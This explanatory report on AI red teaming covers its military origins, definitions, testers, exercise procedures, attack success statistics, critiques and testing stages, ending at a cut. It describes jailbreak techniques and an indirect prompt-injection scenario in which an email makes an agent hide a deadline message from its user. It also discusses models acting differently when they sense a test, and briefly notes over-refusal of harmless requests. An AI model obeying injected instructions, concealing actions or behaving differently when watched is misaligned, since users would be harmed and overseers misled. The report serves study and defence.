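# Red teaming of AI models: when to test, and who should do the testing

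## What is AI red teaming, and who does it?

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. A red teamer might try to get a chatbot to give instructions its developer has forbidden or reveal private data, then record what worked so that the developer can fix it. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people with red-teaming experience and found the same four steps in most exercises: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to provoke bad behaviour, and study the results to reduce that behaviour.

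The large AI companies all speak well of red teaming. People in the field disagree about whether to do it early in a model's development or shortly before release, and about whether it should be done by the developer's own staff or by people the developer does not control. The terms used in both debates come from the military and computer security, and people in AI often use them loosely.

### From war games to computer security

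The term comes from American military exercises of the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US armed forces, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours further back, to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, attribute the red only to the Soviet Union. The colour's origin is therefore a little uncertain. Officers tend to believe in a plan they have drawn up, so the exercise gives somebody else the job of defeating it.

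Armies and intelligence agencies developed several ways of doing that job. One person may build the best possible case against the prevailing view, two sides may act out a conflict, or a team may try to break in, which Singh and colleagues call a vulnerability probe. AI red teaming descends mostly from vulnerability probes.

Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up red teams to attack classified systems and report what needed repair. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still describes a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", and that authorization distinguishes them from real attackers.

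An ethical hacker looks for security flaws in good faith and reports them so that the owner can fix them. Typically, the client and the hacker first agree on which machines are off limits, how much disruption the client will tolerate, and whom to call if something breaks. The hacker then looks for a way in, perhaps through an outdated program or an employee who gives a password to a confident caller. One computer often holds passwords for others, so the hacker searches it and moves on to the next. The hacker stops at the agreed point and writes a report. A criminal might break in the same way, but without agreeing on rules with the owner or reporting the flaws.

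Companies were slow to distinguish helpful hackers from criminal ones. During the 1980s, newspapers and governments portrayed hackers as criminals, and in the 1990s the industry argued about "white hats", who worked openly with companies, and "black hats", who did not. In 1998 the US Senate invited L0pht, a group of hackers, to testify on the need for better security. By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported flaws to them. Before then, most companies and government agencies were far more likely to threaten hackers than to reward them, according to a history by Ellis and Stevens that Singh and colleagues quote.

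Red teaming spread to AI soon afterwards. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and hostile states might abuse the technology, suggested that red teaming of AI would be generally beneficial and noted that systematic stress testing of AI systems in real use had only just begun. Microsoft founded an AI red team that year. In 2022, three other developers published red-teaming work within seven months: DeepMind used one language model to attack another, OpenAI brought in experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic recruited crowd workers. All this happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the public learned of the practice mainly afterwards, partly through an exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023.

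### What counts as a flaw

The most widely quoted definition of AI red teaming comes from the US *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and it is no longer in force. It defined AI red teaming as a "structured" search for an AI system's flaws and weak points, and said that dedicated teams using "adversarial methods" most often do the work, often in collaboration with the developer.

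"Structured" seems to mean that somebody decides beforehand what to test, who gets access and how to record the results. A user who happens to find a flaw in a model's answer and posts it online has not done red teaming.

"Adversarial methods" are those an opponent would use to make the system fail. The order described them as usual but did not require them, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out, so almost any organised test could qualify. Practitioners tend to be stricter. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that participants in a workshop on AI testing generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial testing, though they acknowledged that there are no settled best practices for it. The stricter definition is more useful because red teaming is hard to distinguish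 from ordinary quality control without an imagined opponent.

AI red teaming differs most from computer security testing in what counts as a flaw. Security testers look for faults in the software or in the habits of the people who guard it. The order listed harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse as flaws. An AI model can therefore run exactly as its code specifies, on a server that nobody has broken into, and still count as flawed because of what it writes.

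CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* distinguishes security, the defence of a system against malicious actors, from safety, the reduction of harm from misuse or malfunction. The tasks at DEF CON included examples of both. A participant who coaxed a model into revealing a (fake) credit card number exposed a security flaw, because the model leaked information it was meant to protect. A participant who got a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem exposed a safety flaw, because the fault lay in the answer itself and no information had leaked.

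The two often overlap in practice because a language model receives its developer's instructions and its user's words in the same stream of text, with no firm barrier between them. A user can therefore write a message that the model treats as an instruction from the developer. A jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model past its restrictions, may help someone obtain private data as well as forbidden advice. Attackers may also copy the model itself or plant bad examples in its training data, neither of which requires clever wording. CSET objects to definitions of red teaming that cover only prompts (the messages that users type), because they leave out such attacks.

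### Four neighbouring kinds of test

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) explains that red teamers adapt their attack to the system they are testing, while a benchmark is a fixed set of test cases. In a penetration test, hired experts try, with permission, to break into a network, application or other digital system. A full red team also examines the people and procedures around the technology. Its members are chosen and given an assignment, unlike in a bug bounty, which offers to pay outsiders who report flaws. In an audit, a third party assesses whether a company's safety and security practices are sound, and red teaming can supply only part of the evidence for that assessment.

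The distinction between red teaming and auditing matters in practice. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) cites a warning by Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This seems right, because an engineer who expects a grade has a reason to keep quiet about weak spots. An audit can still include red teaming, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors who examine security and misuse make active attacks a core part of their work rather than rely on checklists alone.

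Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that benchmarks, though cheaper than red teaming and able to produce a score, are inadequate for generative models because the possible inputs and outputs are practically unlimited, the developer cannot know everything in the training data, and customers use the model in ways nobody foresaw. One industry practitioner said that red teaming exists to make up for the lack of good evaluations, and that at her company it served as the evaluation "to some extent".

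Some security professionals do not accept that AI red teaming deserves the name. One told Singh and colleagues that much of it amounts to scanning for normal things that a company should have checked anyway, when a red team ought to be for "the stuff you haven't considered". Majumdar and colleagues similarly complain that a practice that once questioned whole plans and organisations has shrunk to looking for faults in models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) instead treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of the older practice and argues that the two communities would do better work together. The critics are probably right about the history, but the looser usage has stuck. As a result, "we red-teamed this model" conveys very little unless the company also says who tested it, which version they tested, and what they were looking for.

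### The stages through which a model passes

The version matters because a model changes a great deal between its first training and its retirement. The usual order runs as follows.

1. In the first training run, which engineers call pre-training, the developer passes an enormous quantity of text through the model, often with images and computer code as well. The model's internal numbers shift little by little until it predicts the next piece of text well. What comes out can continue a passage but makes an awkward assistant.
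2. During this run and later ones the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one point in its training. A checkpoint is a working model, if an unfinished one, so people can test it while the training goes on.
3. Post-training is the training after that first large run, and it shapes how the model behaves. Here the model learns to follow instructions, to hold a conversation and to decline some requests.
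4. The developer adds safeguards, the measures meant to stop misuse or harmful behaviour. Some sit inside the model, such as the refusals it learned in post-training. Others surround it: filters that block a question or an answer, and monitoring that notices a suspicious customer.
5. In internal deployment the developer's staff use the model in their own work, for example to write software, often before the public has heard of it.
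6. At release outsiders may use the model, usually through a website, an app or a connection for programmers. Pre-release testing is the testing of a final or nearly final model shortly before this point.
7. Later updates change the model, its filters or the tools that it can operate, so the product that people use in December may not be the one that anybody tested in June.

In practice, the stages of development overlap and repeat. Developers return to post-training when a test finds a problem, and they may use a model internally before its outer filters are finished. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides the versions a tester might receive into four: an early snapshot without protective measures, a model with some of them, an unreleased model that has safeguards inside and around it but may still lack the monitoring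 and enforcement of the public version, and the released product. It does not list internal deployment separately. Majumdar and colleagues would start before any model exists, with a red team that asks whether the problem needs AI at all.

### Who does the testing

Some developers keep a permanent AI red team. Google calls the members of its team "ethical hackers", and Microsoft's team includes people from several disciplines, who look for offensive or false content as well as security holes. Employees can start testing early, can see trade secrets and know how the models work. But Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, warn that employees may lack training in languages, history or law, may not be free to refuse the task, and may have signed agreements that stop them from raising concerns in public.

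Hired security researchers come from consulting firms and, increasingly, from small companies that specialise in AI. A developer that cannot afford its own red team may hire one from these firms.

Developers also invite specialists in fields such as biology, medicine and law, because a hacker may get a model to write out a laboratory procedure without knowing whether it would work. OpenAI has brought in outsiders to help test its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) since 2022. It asked more than 50 experts to help test GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, and later had scientists examine how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Specialists outside the sciences also take part, as in the AI Democracy Projects, where state and local election officials judged how five language models answered questions about voting.

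Anthropic recruited several hundred crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and told them to "make the AI behave badly" without giving them special training. The workers also judged whether the AI's answers were harmful, so the results depended partly on their own sense of harm.

According to *Reality Check* (2025), members of the public can be useful red teamers without any skill in attacking systems, because they think of uses and failures that experts would not, such as a model that works poorly with a dialect or a local custom. More than 2,000 volunteers, including children, took part in red teaming at DEF CON in 2023.

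Governments have set up their own institutes. The two most relevant to this report are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers.

The last kind of tester is another AI model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an attacking model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a judging model decides whether the attack succeeded. Developers combine human and automated testing to turn people's ideas into a large number of tests. Ahmad and colleagues explain that at OpenAI, human testers may write a first set of prompts, which a program then uses to generate many more.

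*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts recent exercises with human testers into those with fewer than 100 people, those with 100 to 999, and those with 1,000 or more. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* found in 2024 that developers did most of the red teaming of the most advanced general-purpose systems.

An outside tester is anyone the developer does not employ, even if the developer selects or pays them. Contracted security firms, invited biologists and crowd workers are all outside testers. An outside tester is independent only if their selection, pay and freedom to publish do not depend on the developer approving of their findings. Companies often use "independent" more loosely. Ahmad and colleagues list "independent assessment" as a benefit of external red teaming, but in the campaigns they describe, OpenAI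 decides who takes part and which version of the model they see. These testers may be frank, but whether they are independent depends on whether they would still be invited back and allowed to publish if OpenAI disliked their findings.

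## How is a red-team exercise run, and what does its result prove?

A red-team exercise can prove that a model has a flaw, because the testers have a record of the model failing, but it cannot prove that the model has no other flaws. CSET (2025) therefore recommends treating a result as a snapshot of what happened under particular conditions, though people often take it as an assurance of safety. When a long search turns up little, how reassuring the result is depends on how the testers searched and what they counted as a success.

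### The steps of an exercise

Developers seldom publish their whole red-teaming procedure. Ahmad and colleagues describe the one OpenAI uses for exercises with outside testers. What follows draws mostly on that description, which is a company's account of its own practice.

The exercise starts with a threat model, which is a set of guesses about what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who or what would cause it. OpenAI's staff make the first guesses because they have seen the early test results and expect the new model to be more capable in certain areas. They write questions for each area, such as whether the model would meaningfully change the speed, cost or accuracy of a cyberattack. Outside testers can later add to the list or refine it. A poor threat model is hard to make up for later because testers rarely look for a harm that nobody has thought of.

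The threat model also guides the choice of testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own and seek power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it worried more about misleading pictures and bias. A chemist who can spot a workable poison recipe has no special insight into which faked photograph would mislead voters.

OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will receive. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, while testing one with safeguards shows whether the safeguards work. Testers with API access can send prompts in bulk with a script, while those using the ordinary chat window see what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used special platforms that display several answers side by side.

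If the organiser lists the harms to look for, testers will mostly find those harms, but if they are told only to "try to break it", they may spend their time on failures that would never matter in use. OpenAI gives open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks and more structured ones when it already has a particular threat in mind.

The tester then sends a prompt, reads the answer, changes something and tries again. Some attacks put a forbidden request inside a story or ask the model to play a character. Others disguise the request, perhaps in a less common language, in a cipher or inside an image. DALL·E testers found that they could get sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. An attack may also build up over a long conversation. In an indirect prompt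 injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, without typing anything into the conversation. More technically skilled attackers can run a program to search for strings of characters that disrupt the model, or tamper with the data used to train it.

Testers record each prompt, the model's answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating. Without those reasons, a later reader cannot tell whether "high risk" meant that the answer was dangerous or merely unpleasant.

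After the campaign, OpenAI's staff grade each example by checking whether an existing policy covers it and, if so, whether the model's answer broke that policy. The developer is therefore judging its own product, which is one reason people argue about independence. Sometimes no policy fits. For example, testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This could help a fraudster, and it was also not how the product was supposed to behave. OpenAI decided that the assistant should keep to its preset voices, then built safeguards and a test that detects when it departs from them.

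Developers can repair a flaw with more training, a new filter or a change to the product around the model. OpenAI also tries to turn findings into automatic tests that it can repeat. After testers of DALL·E 3 found gaps concerning misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, OpenAI gave GPT-4 some of their prompts and had it write many more like them. A classifier, also based on GPT-4, then checked whether the language model that passes users' requests to DALL·E 3 refused the bad prompts or rewrote them sufficiently.

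Such a test takes little effort to run on every new version, but it is no longer red teaming in the strict sense, because the prompts don't adapt to the model. If the next version passes, OpenAI learns that the weaknesses it found last time are probably still fixed, but learns little about new ones.

### An experiment with crowd workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports Anthropic's early study with crowd workers. The models tested are long out of date, but the study is still useful because the paper describes the method in so much detail, including what went wrong.

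The red team of 324 people in the United States, most of them recruited through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, made 38,961 attacks. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant without knowing which of several models was answering. At every turn the worker saw two possible answers and chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch the model misbehaving, and it gave Anthropic pairs of better and worse answers for training safer models. At the end of the conversation the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). By the workers' own ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded.

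The study compared models of three sizes and four types. One type was a plain language model with little guidance on how to behave. Another received a prompt with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well. A third generated 16 answers each time and kept the least harmful, as ranked by a scoring model. Anthropic trained the fourth with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that score well. The scores here measured helpfulness and harmlessness, based on a pattern learned from people's choices.

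Models that picked the least harmful of 16 answers were the hardest to attack, though they often avoided harm by giving evasive answers. In the scoring model's ratings, the models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

The prompt with 14 good examples made no discernible difference. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same kind of prompt had seemed to work well in their earlier tests, which used a fixed set of questions. They suggest that the fixed questions may have been less adversarial than a person in conversation. This is probably the study's best argument for red teaming, because a safeguard that looked good on a benchmark had no measurable effect against people who could change their approach.

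The study also shows how payment can shape the data. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so they made more per hour if they finished faster. Some reused one template, changing a word each time. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The main results held up when the researchers adjusted for very prolific workers and for unusually good or bad ones, but the attacks still reflect the ideas of far fewer than 324 people.

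### A public contest at DEF CON

The 2023 exercise at DEF CON was much more open. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, called it the first public assessment of its kind. According to NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers*, the developers due to supply models were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability, and Scale AI built the platform.

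The organisers laid out the tasks like a television quiz. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that a participant could earn 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a particular group.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* counts 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages across 21 challenges. (The headline rounds up the number of messages.) That is about eight conversations per person and nine messages per conversation, so the exercise was broad but shallow, and few people had time to develop an attack that required patience.

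These totals measure effort, not how safe the models were. Even a count of successes would need careful interpretation, because it would combine different kinds of failure, such as a chatbot making a mistake about history and one revealing a credit card number. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. It seems fair to say that gaps existed, but that doesn't establish how often ordinary users would run into them.

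A later DEF CON challenge tried to fix part of this problem. Participants had to find flaws that the model's documentation did not already mention, as one of the prize-winners explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. Almost any model will fail if enough people try to make it fail, so finding a failure that the developer has not disclosed is more informative than showing that the model can fail.

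### A competition to hijack AI agents

More recent exercises often test agents, which are AI models that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a programming environment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 participants attacked 13 models from late 2025 or earlier.

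In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a fake marketing email in the inbox. To succeed, that text has to make the assistant mark an important message about a deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user then sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

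The competition usually had two judges. One was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. The other scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with 7 as the threshold. The organisers based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. They hid the models' names so that participants would not all attack a famous one.

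Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several AI developers and the UK AISI sponsored the competition, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper, so comparisons between companies call for some caution. Newer versions of the models have since been released, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

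### People and programs as attackers

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes one form of automated red teaming. A capable model first lists things that ChatGPT should not help with, such as stealing a car. OpenAI then trains a separate attacking model to get ChatGPT to help with them. The attacking model receives a reward when it succeeds, and another when its attack differs from those it has already tried.

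The reward for variety addresses a common weakness of these programs, which tend either to repeat one trick that works or to produce many new attacks that fail. OpenAI reports that with both rewards, the attacks were more diverse and still effective. Programs also miss successful attacks that their method of judging success doesn't recognise. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* points out that some automated systems judge answers with a classifier trained on an existing collection of offensive messages, so they look only for the sorts of offence in that collection.

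Human testers are slower and cost more than automated attackers, but they notice problems that nobody told them to look for. An automated attacker rewarded for getting illegal advice from GPT-4o would probably not have reported that the model sometimes copied its user's voice. It seems sensible to use people to discover new kinds of failure and programs to measure how common each kind is, which is roughly what OpenAI does.

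Comparisons between human and automated attacks are easy to get wrong. In the human contest described by *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), contestants scored only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's original one. The automated attacks needed only the attacker's task to be completed, so the researchers had to recount the human results under that easier rule.

Another argument for automation is that red teaming can harm the people who do it. A tester may have to think and plan like a harasser or a sex trafficker, then read whatever the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with social media content moderation, which has left some workers with post-traumatic stress disorder. They also warn of "moral injury", the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code. Nobody knows how common such harm is among red teamers, because there is little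 research on them. Anthropic's crowd workers generally said that they enjoyed the task, but they had received clear warnings and could avoid subjects that upset them. An employee with an assigned topic may not have that choice. Some employers offer counselling, but Gillespie and colleagues caution that workers may be too worried about their jobs to use it, so low use does not show that there is little need. They also doubt that automation will solve the problem, because it may draw attention and money away from the people who still have to do the work.

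### What the attack success rate means

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden result. If testers make 200 attempts and 10 succeed, the rate is 5%. The rate can vary because people can count attempts in several ways.

In the competition with AI agents, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 attempts, which gives a success rate of about 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give about 12.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of only 0.5% per attempt, but participants got it to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful tasks (35%) in the main part of the competition at least once. All of these figures are correct, but the share of tasks is probably the most useful for somebody who wants to know whether a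 determined attacker can ever make the agent do something harmful.

A rate of zero needs even more care. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a true rate of 1% would therefore get through this test without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

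An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed if someone repeats it. If an attack works 1% of the time and somebody tries it 100 times, the chance that every try fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

Putting the two calculations together shows how much testing it takes to rule out a patient attacker.

| Attempts by testers, none successful | Highest true rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that 100 further tries at that rate include a success |
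|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | about 1% | about 63% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10% |

In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 tasks. If participants had spread them evenly, each task would have received about 320, and the true success rate on the 24 tasks where nobody succeeded could still be around 0.9%. But participants focused more on some tasks, so the possible rate is higher for those that received fewer attempts.

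All of this assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that once the overall rate is known, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next. Real attempts are rarely independent. If a tester sends 30 slight variations on each of 10 ideas, the 300 prompts are closer to 10 tests than to 300, because the variations tend to succeed or fail together. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 almost identical successful attacks, all written by one participant, across 21 scenarios and nine models.

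An overall attack success rate of 1% can also mean that every attack works once in a hundred tries, or that one attack in a hundred works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating an attack that failed is useless, but whoever finds one that works can post it online, and the success rate for everyone who copies it will be close to 100%.

Real attackers learn from failure and drop what does not work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) suggests how much the choice of attack matters. It reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, an average of roughly 3.4%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 30% of the time. But when the researchers used a subset of the attacks, ten attempts raised the success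 rate to nearly 100% for most models. Presumably those attacks were much stronger than the average attempt.

Test conditions can also make a model look weaker than it would be in use. Participants in the newer competition could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a criminal would usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind, not a measure of security in real use. The bound does not cover attackers who can adapt over several rounds of conversation, because the competition allowed only one round. A company may also ban a customer after the fifth suspicious message, which would prevent the hundred tries assumed in the textbook calculation.

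### Why careful exercises still miss things

Red teams miss some failures because nobody tries the right attack. Anthropic had trained its 2022 models partly on computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no crowd worker ask for a harmful program. The workers' attacks also did not include asking a model to play a malevolent character, which Anthropic's staff found in informal tests could produce harmful answers. Time limits make such gaps worse. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, crowd-sourced testers usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task and concentrated on harms that were quick to produce, so the harder ones may have gone completely untested.

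Testing a model by itself can also miss weaknesses in how it works with other parts of an app, such as a search engine or a weather service. CSET recommends testing whole systems where possible. It also suggests giving testers a version of the same model without safeguards for comparison. If attacks fail equally often on both versions, the safeguards are not the reason they fail.

Graders may disagree about what counts as a success. At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the attacks in a sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale that the attackers had used. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The kappa was 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55 at best. The researchers call this "poor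 to fair" agreement. A 35% success rate from one set of graders would therefore not mean the same thing as 35% from another.

Better instructions can help with that, but some answers need an expert to judge them. The crowd workers sometimes asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether they were qualified to judge the replies. Workers also made 916 attacks that sought personal information. Some of the addresses that the models produced were invented, so an attack could look successful without revealing anything about a real person. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, testers will need to know more and more to recognise a dangerous answer.

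Red-team results can also be hard to reproduce. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time, even if the model hasn't changed. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, including against the models on which they had first worked. Many did not work again, though at least half did on the Claude and GPT models. One successful attack shows that a failure can occur, but estimating how often it occurs requires repeated runs. If the developer updates the model in the meantime, even those results may not apply to the current version.

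A subtler difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Test scenarios can be suspiciously tidy or involve requests that few people would make outside a laboratory. A model that notices these clues may behave more cautiously than it would with a real customer, which makes the measured success rate of attacks too low. Making more attempts reduces statistical uncertainty but does not correct this error.

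Researchers can measure how well a model recognises tests by asking it to sort a mix of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. They can also search its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Neither method shows whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, since it might recognise one and carry on as usual, or act on a suspicion that it never writes down. A better experiment is to give the model the same task with and without the clues that suggest a test, and compare what it does.

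Making tests more realistic should reduce the problem. The competition's coding tasks used copies of real software projects and conversations based on authentic work sessions. Attacks succeeded less often in these tasks (2.5%) than in the other tool-using tasks (4.8%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding tasks may have looked more like the material in the models' safety training. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the gap does not measure evaluation awareness. Still, a model's resistance can vary with the setting, so an attack success rate from one kind of task may not carry over to another.

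### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argue that treating AI red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer but do little to protect them.

The researchers examined six exercises, all from before 2024, including those on GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, Anthropic's crowd-worker study and DEF CON. The organisers differed about what to test for, who should do it and how much to publish. Only half of the exercises had public examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found. Every exercise uncovered problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. The researchers warn that red teaming could become a stamp of approval in these circumstances.

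They also surveyed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt with harms that people may reasonably disagree about, such as hate speech or violent images. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that almost everybody would reject, such as leaks of private information, and 14 covered both. The researchers think this balance is wrong and encourages developers to build models that refuse harmless requests.

Part of the reply is in the paper itself. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and the researchers accept that companies may be using it effectively in private. They object to how much weight companies and governments put on it in public. Ahmad and colleagues cite the paper and agree that red teaming is "not a panacea", but they can also point to repairs it led to, such as those to DALL·E and GPT-4o. Exercises that lead to repairs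 are more than theatre, even if developers exaggerate what they prove.

The absence of any cancelled release is harder to interpret. The developers may have fixed the serious problems in time, or perhaps no finding would have stopped them. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if developers said beforehand what result would delay a release. One of the critics' questions for future exercises is about the threshold of acceptable risk. Ahmad and colleagues go further and say that red teaming needs thresholds set by somebody outside the company.

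A threshold does not help much if nobody inside the company acts on it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it, and found that resistance and inertia within organisations often made it less effective. They recommend red teaming throughout development, so that testers do not first report problems when everyone else is ready to launch.

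## At which points in a model's development can it be tested?

A developer can let people test a model at almost any stage, but what the testers receive depends on the stage. Early on, they may get training material or an unfinished copy of the model. Near the end, they get something close to what customers will use, and after release they can open an account. Some flaws are visible at only one or two of these stages.

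### Before the model is finished

Before training, there is no model to attack, so testers examine the material the model will learn from. This includes ordinary text, sample conversations for it to imitate, and training environments, which are practice tasks with a program that scores each attempt. Most of this work is inspection rather than red teaming, but testers can red-team a training environment by looking for ways to score well without doing the task.

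How much testers can find depends on what the developer discloses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, the developer names the topics and websites it left out of the training data, and the dual-use subjects it kept (those with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology). At the middle level, it adds the proportion of dual-use material and an estimate of how much material its filters missed. At the highest, testers learn how the developer selected and generated the data, and can run controlled searches of it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that reviewers also read the filters' logs to confirm that they removed known kinds of harmful content.

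Testers can find dangerous material this way, or a faulty scoring program that rewards cheating, but they can't find out what the model will learn from it. A model may fail to learn a recipe that appears once in its data, or work out one that doesn't appear there.

Outsiders have rarely seen training data, but that is starting to change. According to *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, frontier developers committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (an outside tester who works inside the developer), and that Accenture can observe training. OpenAI signed agreements with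 four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

Once training is under way, the developer can also give testers checkpoints. Testers can run the same tests on successive checkpoints to see when the model develops a dangerous skill or an unwanted behavior, including behavior that later training removes or hides. They can't test filters that the developer hasn't built yet, and they may underrate the finished model's abilities, since Ahmad and colleagues warn that a version without post-training generally doesn't show their full extent. Such a version may also take extra engineering work to prepare.

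OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. "Early" is vague, since even a checkpoint from a few weeks before release is early compared with the final version.

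The stage of testing also doesn't determine how much access testers have to the model. With what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they can read and change its internal activity in full. A tester might have only black-box access to an early checkpoint, or white-box access to a finished model.

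### With and without safeguards

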